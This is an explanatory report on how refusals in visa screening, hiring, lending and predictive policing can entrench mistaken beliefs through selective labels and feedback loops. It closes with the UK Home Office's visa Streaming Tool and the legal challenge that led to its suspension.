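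Evidence that people behave this way comes mostly from hiring. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) models employers who are unsure how productive one group of workers is and can learn only by hiring from it. Good early experiences can make employers too optimistic, but those employers then hire more people from the group and correct the error. After bad experiences, employers hire fewer people from the group, so their pessimism persists. An online experiment supported the model's main predictions. Participants acting as employers hired one worker in each of 15 rounds, from a majority or a minority group, and earned 220 credits for every puzzle the worker solved. A bad first hire from the minority group reduced later hiring from it. Lepage's *Online Appendix for "Experience-based Discrimination"* reports that other participants received a 440-credit bonus whenever they hired from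 the minority, which more than offset the effect of a bad first hire.

Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, looked for the effect in the records of a large American retailer, where more than 27,000 managers hired for their own departments between 2009 and 2016. They classified a manager's experience with a new worker as good or bad mainly by how long the worker stayed. Managers' first experiences alone reduced their later hiring of Black workers by 7.3%, or about 1,000 fewer Black hires a year, although managers had good and bad experiences at about the same rates with Black and white workers. Existing prejudice could produce a similar pattern, but prejudiced managers should then have taken longer to hire their first Black worker, and Benson and Lepage found no sign of that.

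The managers responded to their own experiences but not to those of colleagues in the same store. Benson and Lepage therefore suggest that hiring algorithms could help by pooling the experience of many managers. Pooling makes an unlucky sample less likely. But when thousands of managers each form their own opinion, some keep hiring from the group, and a worker rejected by one can apply to another. If a visa authority turns an unlucky sample into a national rule, no officer is left to admit the group and discover the mistake. British visa officers seldom learn what their applicants did afterwards, so the retail result is more relevant to how a government builds its risk profiles than to what individual officers come to believe.

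### Self-fulfilling prophecies and statistical discrimination

In a self-fulfilling prophecy, unlike an untested belief, the decision causes the conduct that someone predicted. The standard economic example is a 1993 model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. Oxera's *Discrimination in labour markets* explains that employers in the model believe one group is less qualified and rarely give its members good jobs. Members then have less reason to acquire qualifications, so fewer of them do, and the employers' belief becomes true.

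This is a form of statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by their group's average. Benson and Lepage point out that in the classic models, employers in equilibrium act on true differences between groups. The belief in Coate and Loury's model is therefore accurate, even though the two groups may have started out with equal ability. In the 20-visitor example, nothing about the unlucky group has changed, and the belief about it remains false.

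If a government admitted another 200 people from the unlucky 5% group, about ten would breach, and it would see that its rule was wrong. But if the group's conduct really had worsened because of how the government treated it, the same test would seem to justify the refusals. Something like this could happen with visas. A visitor who doubts that she will ever get another visa has less to lose by overstaying than one who expects to come back every summer. To detect this effect, the government would have to make future visas more certain for people who go home on time, and then see whether conduct improved.

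*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) names the two processes. In a model feedback loop, earlier decisions determine which cases end up in the data. In an outcome feedback loop, the decision changes the outcome, and the changed outcome is then used in later training. An untested refusal requires only a model feedback loop, while Coate and Loury's employers are in an outcome feedback loop. The two can also occur together, for example if a government admits very few people from a group and those few behave worse because they expect no second visit.

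### Self-confirming equilibrium

A concept from game theory comes closer to the untested refusal. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes players who each do the best they can given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in the game, but may be wrong about what would follow from moves that nobody makes. Because nobody makes those moves, nobody sees evidence against the beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, the more familiar concept, beliefs must also be right about the unused moves.

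*A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a single decision-maker facing chance, which is roughly the position of a visa authority. In its example, a woman bets repeatedly on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn holding 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow. She knows only that there are 90 in total. She bets on green and wins 39% of the time. That is better than the one-third she would expect if the colours were equally common, so she may conclude that green is the best bet and stay with it. She is right about how often green wins, but black would win half the time. A few unlucky early bets on black could have led her to stop choosing it permanently.

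A government with a settled refusal policy can likewise be right about the people it admits and wrong about those it refuses. But an equilibrium of this kind can also include a true belief that nobody has tested, such as a correct view that some group is very risky. The concept describes a state in which learning has stopped, and does not show how likely a decision-maker is to end up there.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, examine how long the two kinds of error last. A government that wrongly expects a new policy to work will try it and see it fail, but one that wrongly expects it to fail will never try it and so gets no new data. They model this as a choice between an existing policy with a known payoff of 0 and a new one that pays +1 or −1 each time, with unknown odds. The table gives their estimates of learning effectiveness, the share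 of time the decision-maker spends on the better policy, with later periods counting for less. The discount factor measures patience, so at 0.9, next period's payoff is worth 90% of this period's.

| Average payoff of the new policy: expected and true | Discount factor | Wrongly expects it to work | Wrongly expects it to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 from zero, on opposite sides | 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.000 |
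| 0.2 from zero, on opposite sides | 0.9 | 0.392 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 from zero, on opposite sides | 0.5 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 from zero, on opposite sides | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.000 |
| Expected 0.2 from zero, true 0.9 on the other side | 0.9 | 0.706 | 0.965 |

If we read the new policy as admitting a group, the third column describes a mistaken decision to admit and the fourth a mistaken decision to refuse. Fudenberg and Levine describe learning in the first case as "gradual and sure" and in the second as "all or nothing". An impatient decision-maker who wrongly expects the group to do badly never tries admitting it. A patient one who is only mildly pessimistic does try, and then often does better than someone who mistakenly admitted a group, because admitting the group is both the way to learn the truth and the better policy. Mistaken refusals are therefore the worse error when the decision-maker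 is impatient or strongly pessimistic, but not always.

Governments may well behave like the impatient decision-maker, since a minister will hear about this year's overstayers but get little credit for visitors who go home. Governments may have even less reason to experiment than the model implies, because its decision-maker bears the whole loss from missing a good policy, whereas much of the loss from refusing a trustworthy visitor falls on the visitor and the people she meant to see.

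### When using the model changes who applies

In performative prediction, a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, using a model changes the population it is meant to describe. They write D(θ) for the population's features and outcomes once a model θ is in use. For example, visa applicants who hear that savings count might borrow money for a month to improve a bank statement, which changes their recorded features but not their chance of going home. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a lender can see such changes in its applicants' features but can't easily tell whether their risk of default has changed too. It uses the term "outcome performativity" for cases where only the outcome changes, such as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

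Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining can still converge on a stable model, meaning one that best fits the population it produces. This happens if the population reacts mildly enough to each new model and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. Their proof assumes that the developer sees everybody's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* examines the case where the developer sees outcomes only for people the model accepts.

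In its central example, borrowers do not react to the lender's decisions, and all of them would repay. They differ only in a feature x, which is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the rest, and is unrelated to repayment. The lender scores each person as θ times x, where θ can be anything from 0 to some maximum, and accepts people who score at least zero. If the lender had everyone's outcomes, the best value of θ would be 0, and it would accept everybody. If it starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only the people with x = +1. All of them repay, so retraining on their outcomes pushes θ to its maximum, as if a high x predicted repayment. The lender still refuses the other 90%, now with great confidence, although all of them would have repaid.

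The example depends on a very crude model, which has no constant term and so cannot represent everybody repaying whatever their x. More flexible models would avoid this particular failure. But the example proves that retraining on accepted cases is not guaranteed in general to find the right model, even when the population never changes.

The proposed remedy is to give each refused person a range of possible outcomes and train against the worst case within it. The range comes from accepted people with similar features, assuming that risk changes only gradually as features change. Suppose that approved visa applicants with £5,000 in savings breach at a rate of 6%, and that £1,000 more or less in savings can change the rate by at most 2 percentage points. Refused applicants with £4,000 then have a breach rate between 4% and 8%, and those with £2,000 between 0% and 12%. The range widens as refused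 people become less like anyone accepted, until it is uninformative.

In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the method came close to matching a lender that saw every outcome, and the average range for refused applicants shrank to 8 percentage points. Adding data from earlier rounds to ordinary retraining barely helped. But the main tests gave the method the true limit on how fast risk can change. A lender with a fixed threshold cannot estimate that limit from accepted cases alone, and an additional test estimated it from a few applicants accepted at random. The theory also guarantees only that the model stays within some distance of the stable one, not that retraining converges. In visa screening, the assumption of a limit on how fast risk changes would be hardest to defend for nationality, because there is no natural measure of distance between countries.

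### Equal treatment among the accepted

Missing outcomes can also hide that a policy refuses a larger share of trustworthy people in one group than in another. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a lender whose decisions affect borrowers' future circumstances and who wants to treat two groups fairly over time. Equality of opportunity, a common standard of fairness, requires the lender to accept the same share of creditworthy people from each group. If the lender checks this using only the people it accepted, it will always pass, because every creditworthy person in that sample was accepted. A visa office would make the same mistake if it looked only at visitors who complied and noted that all of them had received visas, whatever their nationality. Valdrighi and colleagues also prove that two other common measures of fairness can show no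 gap among accepted people when there is one in the whole population.

The SELLF algorithm predicts the missing outcomes of rejected people, giving more weight to accepted people who resemble them. It also penalises policies that separate accepted and rejected people too sharply, because that makes the predictions unreliable. In a lending simulation based on American credit scores, four standard algorithms accepted creditworthy people from two groups at rates that differed by 0.30 to 0.41. SELLF reduced the gap to 0.03, about the same as the 0.05 of an algorithm that had data on every outcome. SELLF accepted riskier applicants to do this, and earned the lender about 61% less than an algorithm that optimised only for profit. In a simulation of school admissions, no algorithm got the gap below the target of 0.05.

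Valdrighi and colleagues started from real data but invented the rules for how people's circumstances changed, so their results can't be used to predict what would happen at a bank or a visa office. Their guarantee also requires overlap, although a chance of acceptance under an earlier policy counts too. A version of SELLF that refused everyone below a certain score broke this condition and still did well in the lending simulation, with a gap of 0.05. That is encouraging for mild violations, but it does not justify relying on such a method for a nationality that officers have always refused.

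### When the mistake corrects itself

A mistaken belief about a group can correct itself if officers still approve some of its members, which is more likely when a tool only triages applications and leaves the decision to officers. Suppose the government keeps a running total for the group with a true rate of 5% that had three breaches in its first 20 visits. If officers approve 20 more people from the group and one breaches, the total is four in 40, which no longer exceeds 10%. This correction takes longer for groups with fewer applicants. If officers approve 2% of applicants, a group with 1,000 applicants a year will have 20 approvals within a year, but a group with 50 will need 20 years. Denrell shows that the bias towards pessimism persists even when people choose a disfavoured option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Officers are also likely to approve the safest-looking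 members of a flagged group, whose conduct may make the whole group look safer than it is.

Some people from a refused group may still arrive by another route, such as a work or family visa with its own rules. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, similarly finds that bad first impressions of people last longer than good ones, but are more likely to change when the two people keep meeting anyway. How much these other arrivals help correct mistaken refusals depends on whether they behave like the visitors whom officers refused.

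A group can also benefit from evidence about other people who share its features. If a tool scores applicants on savings, employment and past travel, the conduct of approved applicants from one country will change the scores of similar applicants from another. This helps only if those features predict the same conduct in both countries. It does not correct a separate penalty for nationality, because approvals from other countries provide no evidence about whether that penalty is right.

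A government could let old records expire. If it deleted a group's record after five years and admitted another 20 people from that group, the unlucky 5% group would have a 92.5% chance of passing this time. Groups with a true rate of 15% would also get a second chance, which would lead to about three breaches for every 20 people admitted. The government could get similar evidence without waiting for records to expire by approving a few applicants at random.

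Finally, officers can overrule the tool. An officer who knows an applicant's employer might approve her despite a high risk score, and she might go home on time. Her return corrects the tool only if someone records it and the tool's developers use that record. CARS's risk profiles are based on asylum claims and deception refusals, so a visitor who goes home on time can improve her group's profile only if the developers also count visas that ended without trouble.

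## When refusals are counted as evidence of risk

An untested belief becomes even harder to correct when officials count their own refusals as evidence for it. In this second form of self-confirming refusal, an authority measures people's risk partly by its past decisions about them or by what its own checks have found.

Refusals can be counted as evidence of risk in two ways, which need different remedies. Officials may count a refusal as a bad outcome whether or not the officer was right to refuse. Or they may check some people more closely than others, and so find more deception among them. In that case, the comparison between groups can be false even if every finding is accurate.

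### Counting the refusal itself

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 5% of each would breach the terms of a visa. After an old scandal, officers refuse 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and the refusals are unrelated to how people would behave. Of the 900 people approved from A, 45 breach, and of the 700 from B, 35 do. If officials score each group by the conduct of the people they admitted, both groups score 5%. If they count refusals and breaches together as "adverse outcomes", group A scores 14.5% and group B 33.5%, a difference due entirely to the officers' refusals.

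The gap in refusals then depends on how strongly officers respond to the score. If each extra point in the score adds half a percentage point to next year's refusal rate, the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 9.5, and a year later to about 4.5. If each extra point adds a full percentage point, the gap is still about 12 points after ten years. If officers responded slightly more strongly than that, the gap would grow. Counting refusals as evidence of risk therefore always delays the correction of a mistake, but it makes the mistake larger only if officers rely heavily on the score.

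### Looking harder in one place

Suppose two groups each send 10,000 applications a year, and 4% of each group's applications, or 400, contain some deception. A check always detects it, and nothing else does. Officials make 8,000 checks a year, choosing applications at random within each group, and check 20% of group A and 60% of group B. They find 80 deceptive applications in A and 240 in B, so the recorded rates are 0.8% and 2.4% of all applications. Group B looks three times as dishonest as group A only because officials checked it three times as often. The table shows what they would record the following year under different rules for dividing the 8,000 checks.

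| Rule for next year's checks | Share checked, A and B | Recorded rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to this year's recorded rates | 20% and 60% | 0.8% and 2.4% |
| Only groups with a recorded rate above 2% | 0% and 80% | 0% and 3.2% |
| Equally | 40% and 40% | 1.6% and 1.6% |

Under the proportional rule, the false gap stays the same. Group B accounts for three-quarters of the detections, so it gets three-quarters of the checks and again accounts for three-quarters of the detections. Under the threshold rule, the gap doubles and group A appears to contain no deception.

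The proportional rule also exaggerates real differences. Suppose group B's true rate is 4.4%, a tenth higher than A's, and officials start by checking both groups equally. The ratio of B's checks to A's then grows by a tenth each year, and after ten years officials are making about 2.6 times as many checks on B as on A.

If officials divide detections by checks, they get 4% for both group A (80 out of 2,000) and group B (240 out of 6,000). This works because the checks were random, but officers usually start with the applications that look most suspicious. Suppose that the 2,000 they pick from A include 240 of its 400 deceptive applications, and the 6,000 they pick from B include 360 of its 400. Although the groups are still equally honest, A now looks worse on detections per check (12% versus 6%), and B looks worse on detections per application (3.6% versus 2.4%).

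### Police patrols and runaway feedback

The best-known analysis of this problem concerns predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to direct patrols. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated one such program, PredPol, on drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained why with a simple model.

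In one model of police patrols, an urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour. When the two crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols is random, with a distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The police never learn that the rates are equal. If visa officials chose their checks this way, starting with 80 balls for group A and 240 for group B, A's share of the checks would settle around 25%, most likely between 20% and 30%.

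When the crime rates differ at all, the result is more extreme. With rates of 10% and 11%, the second neighbourhood eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52.4% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with figures for the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug incidents. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but the model eventually assigned it 100%.

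Their correction discards findings in proportion to how often police look for them. If police patrol one neighbourhood 90% of the time, it discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. A survey statistician would get the same result by giving each finding less weight the more likely a check was. In the visa example, that means dividing 80 by 0.2 and 240 by 0.6, which gives the true figure of 400 for both groups. In the simulations, the correction brought patrols close to the right shares.

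Residents' crime reports also help because they do not depend on where the police went. Ensign and colleagues stress that such reports cannot remove the error completely, but their formula suggests that the remaining error can be small. If two neighbourhoods have crime rates of 10% and 11%, and reported and discovered crimes get equal weight, the second neighbourhood gets 53.6% of patrols instead of 100%. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate. A later study of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues found that a model built on victims' reports alone can overlook districts where people report less.

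In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed crime records from Baltimore for 300 simulated days. They compared PredPol with an older, simpler method that maps where crimes have clustered, using either one month of records or a longer history. In eight settings, they measured how unequally police were spread among neighbourhoods relative to crime. This inequality grew over time in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the longer history. But in six settings, PredPol spread police the most evenly of the three on average.

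The gap did not grow steadily, because changes in reported crime sometimes drew patrols to new areas and narrowed it for a while. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used only aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most settings when it used all crimes. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crimes as the only crimes and ignored any deterrent effect of patrols, so the results are better evidence about the algorithms than about Baltimore. The results do show that a crude tool can have this problem too.

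The correction is harder to apply outside the urn model. It was designed for records produced by police activity, and *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) says it is unclear whether it works for systems that also use data such as weather and holidays. In visa screening, officials also need to know how likely an application was to be checked before they can weight a finding properly, and they don't know this when an officer calls an employer on a hunch.

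### Refusal rates as official tests

Several governments have written refusal rates into their rules. The most explicit rules govern ETIAS, the European Union's planned travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa, such as Britons and Americans. Article 33, in *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, describes the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". The system compares each application with risk indicators that officials have chosen, so it is a matching tool, not a trained model. The indicators can combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation. Officials may not base the indicators solely on sex or age, or use information that reveals characteristics such as race, religion or political opinion.

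The European Commission is to use several kinds of statistics to define the risks behind these indicators. One is "abnormal rates of overstaying and refusals of entry" for a specific group of travellers, which covers both travellers' conduct and border guards' decisions. Another is abnormal rates of refusal by ETIAS itself because of a security, immigration or epidemic risk. The Commission is also to use correlations between answers on the application form and either overstaying or refusal of entry, together with evidence from member states and health agencies. According to a European Parliament summary, officials then derive characteristics of traveller groups from the statistics, use those characteristics to identify specific risks, and base the indicators on those risks.

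This could become circular. An indicator sends more people from some group to closer examination, officials refuse more of them, and at the next review the group's refusal rate is "abnormal". The Commission must review the risks at least every six months, and officials must evaluate the indicators after use. These checks could break the circle, but Article 33 does not specify which results officials should use to evaluate the indicators. If they use refusals, an indicator that merely leads to more refusals will look successful.

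ETIAS is not operating yet, so there are no ETIAS refusals to count. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay in August 2026, and in October Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) found that there was still no launch date and that a start in 2026 was unlikely. Overstay figures are to come from the Entry/Exit System, a database of border crossings. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reports that the EU completed the system's rollout on 10 April 2026 but let border posts suspend fingerprint and face checks at busy times. In September, Liang's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (2026) reported that officials had informally allowed nine countries to put off full checks indefinitely. If gaps in these records make it harder to match departures with arrivals, risk assessments may rely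 more on refusals when ETIAS starts.

The United States uses visa refusal rates to decide which countries' nationals can visit without a visa. Under the statute, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, a country can qualify if refusals over the previous two years averaged "less than 2.0 percent" of all visitor visa decisions for its nationals and each year's refusals stayed within a separate limit. It can also qualify with a rate below 3% in the previous year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Waiver Program*. Either way, the country must let Americans visit on similar terms. The programme accounted for 22.9 million admissions in fiscal 2019, or 31% of all temporary visitor admissions.

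The Visa Waiver Program's refusal-rate test counts officers' opinions, but it does not automatically lead to more refusals. A country that misses the limit keeps its visa requirement, and the test does not require officers to be stricter with its nationals the next year. The main danger is that a mistaken belief about a country affects all its travellers, including those who would have got a visa anyway. U.S. Customs and Border Protection also reports overstays by country, which measure travellers' conduct, and *Adding Countries to the Visa Waiver Program* (Kolker and Levin, 2024) compares the two measures. The homeland security secretary could once waive the refusal limit, but the Congressional Research Service reports that this power lapsed in July 2009 because the department had no biometric system able to verify at least 97% of departures by air, which left the limit fixed.

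Australia places countries and education providers in evidence levels, which affect how much proof of money and English a student visa applicant must supply. The Department of Home Affairs has calculated these levels by combining refusals, with more weight given to those for fraud, with visa cancellations, unlawful stays and applications for protection. The data on students' conduct can show that a rating is wrong. But applicants who must supply more documents give officers more chances to find a fault, so unequal scrutiny can still raise the refusal figures.

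In Britain, the government uses refusals to judge universities. To keep its licence to sponsor foreign students, a university must hold the refusal rate among the applicants it sponsors below a limit, which was 10% from 2014. In May 2025 the government announced plans to lower it to 5%. The same assessment has also required at least 90% of sponsored students to enrol and at least 85% to complete their courses. A university close to the refusal limit has good reason to stop recruiting in countries where officers refuse many applicants. Officers then receive fewer applications from those countries, and the Home Office learns less about how students from there behave.

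The risk profiles in CARS, Britain's visa routing tool, count only refusals for deception, whereas ordinary refusals contributed to the nationality list in an earlier British tool. Leaving out ordinary refusals removes much of the problem of counting refusals as evidence of risk, but uneven scrutiny can still affect the profiles. Complex cases go to better-trained officers, who should find more deception in them even if it is no more common there.

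### A refusal that follows the applicant

Refusals also accumulate on an individual's record. British and American visa forms ask about earlier refusals, and an applicant who hides one risks another refusal for deception. An earlier refusal can be relevant, for example if the previous officer interviewed the applicant and learned something missing from the new application. But if the refusal rested only on papers that the new officer can also see, counting it means counting the same evidence twice.

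Suppose an officer starts from a 10% chance of a breach, or odds of 1 to 9, and refuses anyone above 20%. An applicant's low bank balance triples the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%, so the officer refuses her. The next year she has healthy savings, and her estimated chance of a breach would be back at 10% without the refusal. But a new officer treats the refusal as a separate warning, which triples the odds to 1 to 3 again, and refuses her. If a third officer counts both refusals a year later, her odds reach 1 to 1, or 50%, although both refusals stem from a bank balance that is two years out of date.

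Old decisions can also affect whom officers stop on arrival. British border systems flag travellers with a "negative immigration history". The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (2026) defines this as past behaviour or outcomes reflecting non-compliance, "adverse decisions, or credibility concerns". An officer may therefore stop a traveller because a colleague once refused her. An October 2025 instruction set out how to remove outdated entries, but staff repeatedly told inspectors that such entries still caused unnecessary stops.

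Other examinations start with an officer's own doubts. Border Force, which runs British border controls, requires officers to question further anyone whose nationality, identity, credibility or documents they doubt. Whether they do so also depends on how busy they are. Staff said managers had pressed them to admit passengers the officers wanted to examine, because long queues attracted more attention from senior managers than refusals did. Some thought the approach depended on which manager was on duty. The people officers examine are therefore not a representative sample of arrivals, or even of suspicious arrivals.

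In 2025, 18,279 people left after Border Force refused them entry, equal to 0.03% of non-British arrivals. Of those 18,279 people, 29% were Romanian. The inspection does not say how many Romanians officers questioned, so it is impossible to tell from this share whether Romanians were more likely than others to break the rules or only more likely to be questioned. Border Force gave "Not Satisfied Genuine Visitor" as the reason in 53% of the cases where it recorded one. That reason is a prediction about what the person would do if admitted, which cannot be checked once they are refused.

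The records would be a poor basis for a risk profile for other reasons too. The published totals include stowaways found at the border, whose refusal involves almost no judgement, and people who chose to go home before an officer decided their case. Of 9,271 refusal records from the first half of 2025, 708 had no reason code, and one gave the date of removal as 2 February 1016. The inspectors read 100 files closely and could not find a clearly argued decision in 25 of them.

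The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration found no obviously wrong refusal among the 100 it examined and concluded that there was no evidence of inappropriate refusals. But the inspectors did not set out to test whether each decision was correct, and the files contain only what officers wrote at the time. The inspection gives some reason to doubt that refusals at the British border strongly affect later profiles. Officers said they felt cut off from intelligence work, and the inspectors saw little evidence that refusals contributed to it. Any feedback there probably works mainly through individual travellers' records.

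### When refusals are good evidence

Officials can reasonably defend using refusals as evidence of risk. Officers do not refuse applicants at random, and a proven forgery is a fact about the application, whatever the applicant would have done after arrival. Data on how travellers behave after entry are also often so poor that a government that ignored refusals might have little other evidence.

For ordinary refusals, the defence holds only if officers apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose they refuse 70% of people who would breach and 15% of people who would comply. A group with a true breach rate of 5% is then refused about 18% of the time, and a group with a rate of 15% about 23% of the time. The refusal rates put the groups in the right order but greatly understate the difference. If officers are warier of the first group and refuse 25% of its compliant members, its refusal rate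 rises to about 27%, and the safer group looks riskier. Officials cannot detect this reversal from refusal rates alone.

Forgeries are better evidence of risk than refusals because they depend less on an officer's opinion. A bank, for example, can confirm that it never issued a statement. To compare groups, officials still need to know how many applications they checked and how they chose them, and to record forgeries separately from failed checks and general doubts. Even then, the forgery rate doesn't measure overstaying. A proven forgery is also much stronger evidence about the same applicant's next application than about an application from a stranger of the same nationality. If a single visa agent supplied most of the forged papers from a country, a profile based on the agent would catch more deception and flag fewer honest applicants than one based on nationality.

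The worst-case bounds on breaches provide another justification for the American visa waiver test. Overstay figures cover only people who received visas, but lifting the visa requirement would also let in people whom officers now refuse. If officers refuse 2.9% of a country's applicants and 1% of the rest overstay, the rate for all applicants is between about 1% and 3.9%, however poorly the officers judged them. If they refuse 20%, the range is from 0.8% to 20.8%. A low refusal rate is therefore reassuring about the people who apply, though not about those who would travel only if they needed no visa. A high refusal rate means that the government knows little about how the country's applicants would behave. That is a sensible reason for Congress to be cautious, but it is not evidence that the applicants would overstay.

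## The UK visa Streaming Tool and its replacement

From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office sorted visa applications with a tool that relied partly on a list of nationalities. A nationality could get onto that list because officers had refused many of its applicants. The Home Office withdrew the tool after a legal challenge. Its eventual successor, CARS, no longer counts ordinary refusals in this way, but still uses nationality and findings of deception.

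### How the Streaming Tool rated applications

The Streaming Tool gave each application a red, amber or green rating for high, medium or low risk. According to Neal, it based the rating on what officials called Global Visa Risk Status data, which included nationality. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that officers had to spend more time on a red application and, if they wanted to approve it, justify this to someone more senior. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

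The tool automatically gave a red rating to applicants whose nationality was on a secret list. For everyone else, nationality could still contribute to a red or amber rating alongside other factors. The Home Office confirmed in a letter that nationality was one of the factors but did not reveal how the tool weighed them.

According to the public record, the tool used a set of rules and a list that officials compiled from statistics. Analysts may have used past cases to choose the weights, but there is no public evidence of a model trained on individual applications. The UK Human Rights Blog's comparison of the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its own behaviour in response to results, is therefore misleading. Any feedback from refusals to ratings went through the officials who maintained the list.

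If every unsuccessful application was a refusal, the success rates imply that officers refused 0.5% of green applicants and 51.41% of red ones. Nobody could observe how refused applicants would have behaved, so even with perfect exit records, the worst-case range for the breach rate would have been half a percentage point wide for green applicants and more than 51 points wide for red ones. The Home Office therefore had the least evidence about the applicants it considered riskiest. Still, nearly half the red applicants received visas, and their conduct could have shown that the ratings were too harsh if anyone had tracked it.

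### The inspectors' warnings

The border inspectorate, ICIBI, examined the tool in 2017 in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*. According to Neal, the inspectorate's main worry was that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool". Because of confirmation bias, an officer who sees a red rating may look for reasons to refuse and give less weight to evidence in the applicant's favour. The inspectors found that the Home Office's quality checks took no account of this danger, and the department's published response lists a recommendation to correct that.

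Accounts of the later court case sometimes overstate this finding. The UK Human Rights Blog reports that the inspectors said the tool had already become a decision-making tool, whereas Neal describes a concern that it might become one.

The inspectorate returned to the subject in a 2020 report. EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*, an immigration news service's summary, quotes the report's main findings. Interviews, observation and approval rates made the inspectors confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. They were less sure that officers considered each green application individually, because of daily targets, limited quality checks and an approval rate that staff in Croydon put at 99.5%.

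Officers approved 48.59% of red applications, so refusal was not automatic, but they might have approved, say, 70% if they had not seen the ratings. Excessive suspicion of red applications would also have been harder to discover than careless approval of green ones.

### The legal challenge

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool with help from Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology. Foxglove's *papers filed for judicial review of the Home Office’s visa algorithm* describes months of letters to the Home Office after the case began in October 2019. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) reports that JCWI filed its claim in June 2020. The barristers' summary, *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (Monckton Chambers, 2020), sets out arguments about discrimination,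 irrationality and confirmation bias.

The discrimination argument was based on the Equality Act 2010, which counts nationality as part of race and generally forbids public bodies to treat people worse because of it. A minister can authorise different treatment, and the Home Office had such an authorisation. But according to the UK Human Rights Blog, the authorisation allowed the tool only to mark applications for "more rigorous examination". JCWI argued that the ratings also influenced whether officers granted the visa. If so, the Home Office was using nationality in a way the minister had not authorised.

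Confirmation bias was central to the case. Foxglove pointed to the 2017 inspection and to the gap between the success rates of red and green applications. The gap is weak evidence of bias by itself, because a tool that sorted applications accurately would also produce one. Officers who never saw the ratings might have refused just as many red applications.

The Home Office could have tested whether the red rating affected officers' decisions, which was the legal question, by hiding the rating in a random half of red cases and comparing refusal rates. If officers had refused 51% of applicants when they saw the rating and 30% when they did not, the rating would have caused about 21 extra refusals per 100 applicants. The test would not require knowing how refused applicants would have behaved, but it also would not show whether the extra refusals were mistaken.

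The irrationality argument concerned the feedback loop. English courts can overturn an official decision as irrational if no reasonable authority could have made it, and JCWI's reasoning ran as follows:

1. A nationality could go on the list if officials associated it with many "adverse events".
2. Adverse events included overstaying and illegal work, but also visa refusals.
3. The tool automatically rated applicants from listed nationalities red.
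4. Officers refused red applications more often than others.
5. Listing a nationality therefore led to more refusals, which helped to keep it on the list.

The conclusion was that the tool rated some people as high-risk partly because it had rated others of their nationality that way before. This can happen even if officers are unbiased. When they scrutinise applications more closely, they will find more gaps and inconsistencies even in honest ones, and any extra refusals count as adverse events.

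Whether the loop could keep a nationality on the list depends on the list's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 200 adverse events per 1,000 applicants, and 5% of applicants from each of two countries would breach if admitted. Officers normally refuse 10% of applicants from each country, which gives 100 refusals and 45 breaches, or 145 adverse events. After a visa scandal, officers refuse 20% of applicants from one country for a year. That gives 200 refusals and 40 breaches, or 240 adverse events, so the country goes on the list. If the red ratings then lead officers to refuse 30%, the country has 335 adverse events in each later year, even after the scandal ends. The other country stays at 145 and off the list, although its applicants are just as likely to breach.

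With a threshold of 400, neither country would be listed. The Home Office did not publish the list or enough information about its criteria to show which situation was closer to the truth. JCWI had a good argument that the rules could keep a nationality on the list because of its refusals, but outsiders could not check whether this had happened to any particular nationality.

JCWI's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020) adds that enforcement teams targeted some nationalities because they believed those people were easier to remove from the country. If so, this targeting would have inflated the breach counts for those nationalities too, and leaving refusals out of the count would not have been enough to make the list fair.

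### What the Home Office conceded

Government lawyers replied on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign of the process". The suspension took effect on 7 August. Until the redesign was complete, staff would sort applications by facts about the individual and ignore nationality. The Home Office also agreed to assess the new system's effects on equality and data protection, and planned to finish the redesign by 30 October.

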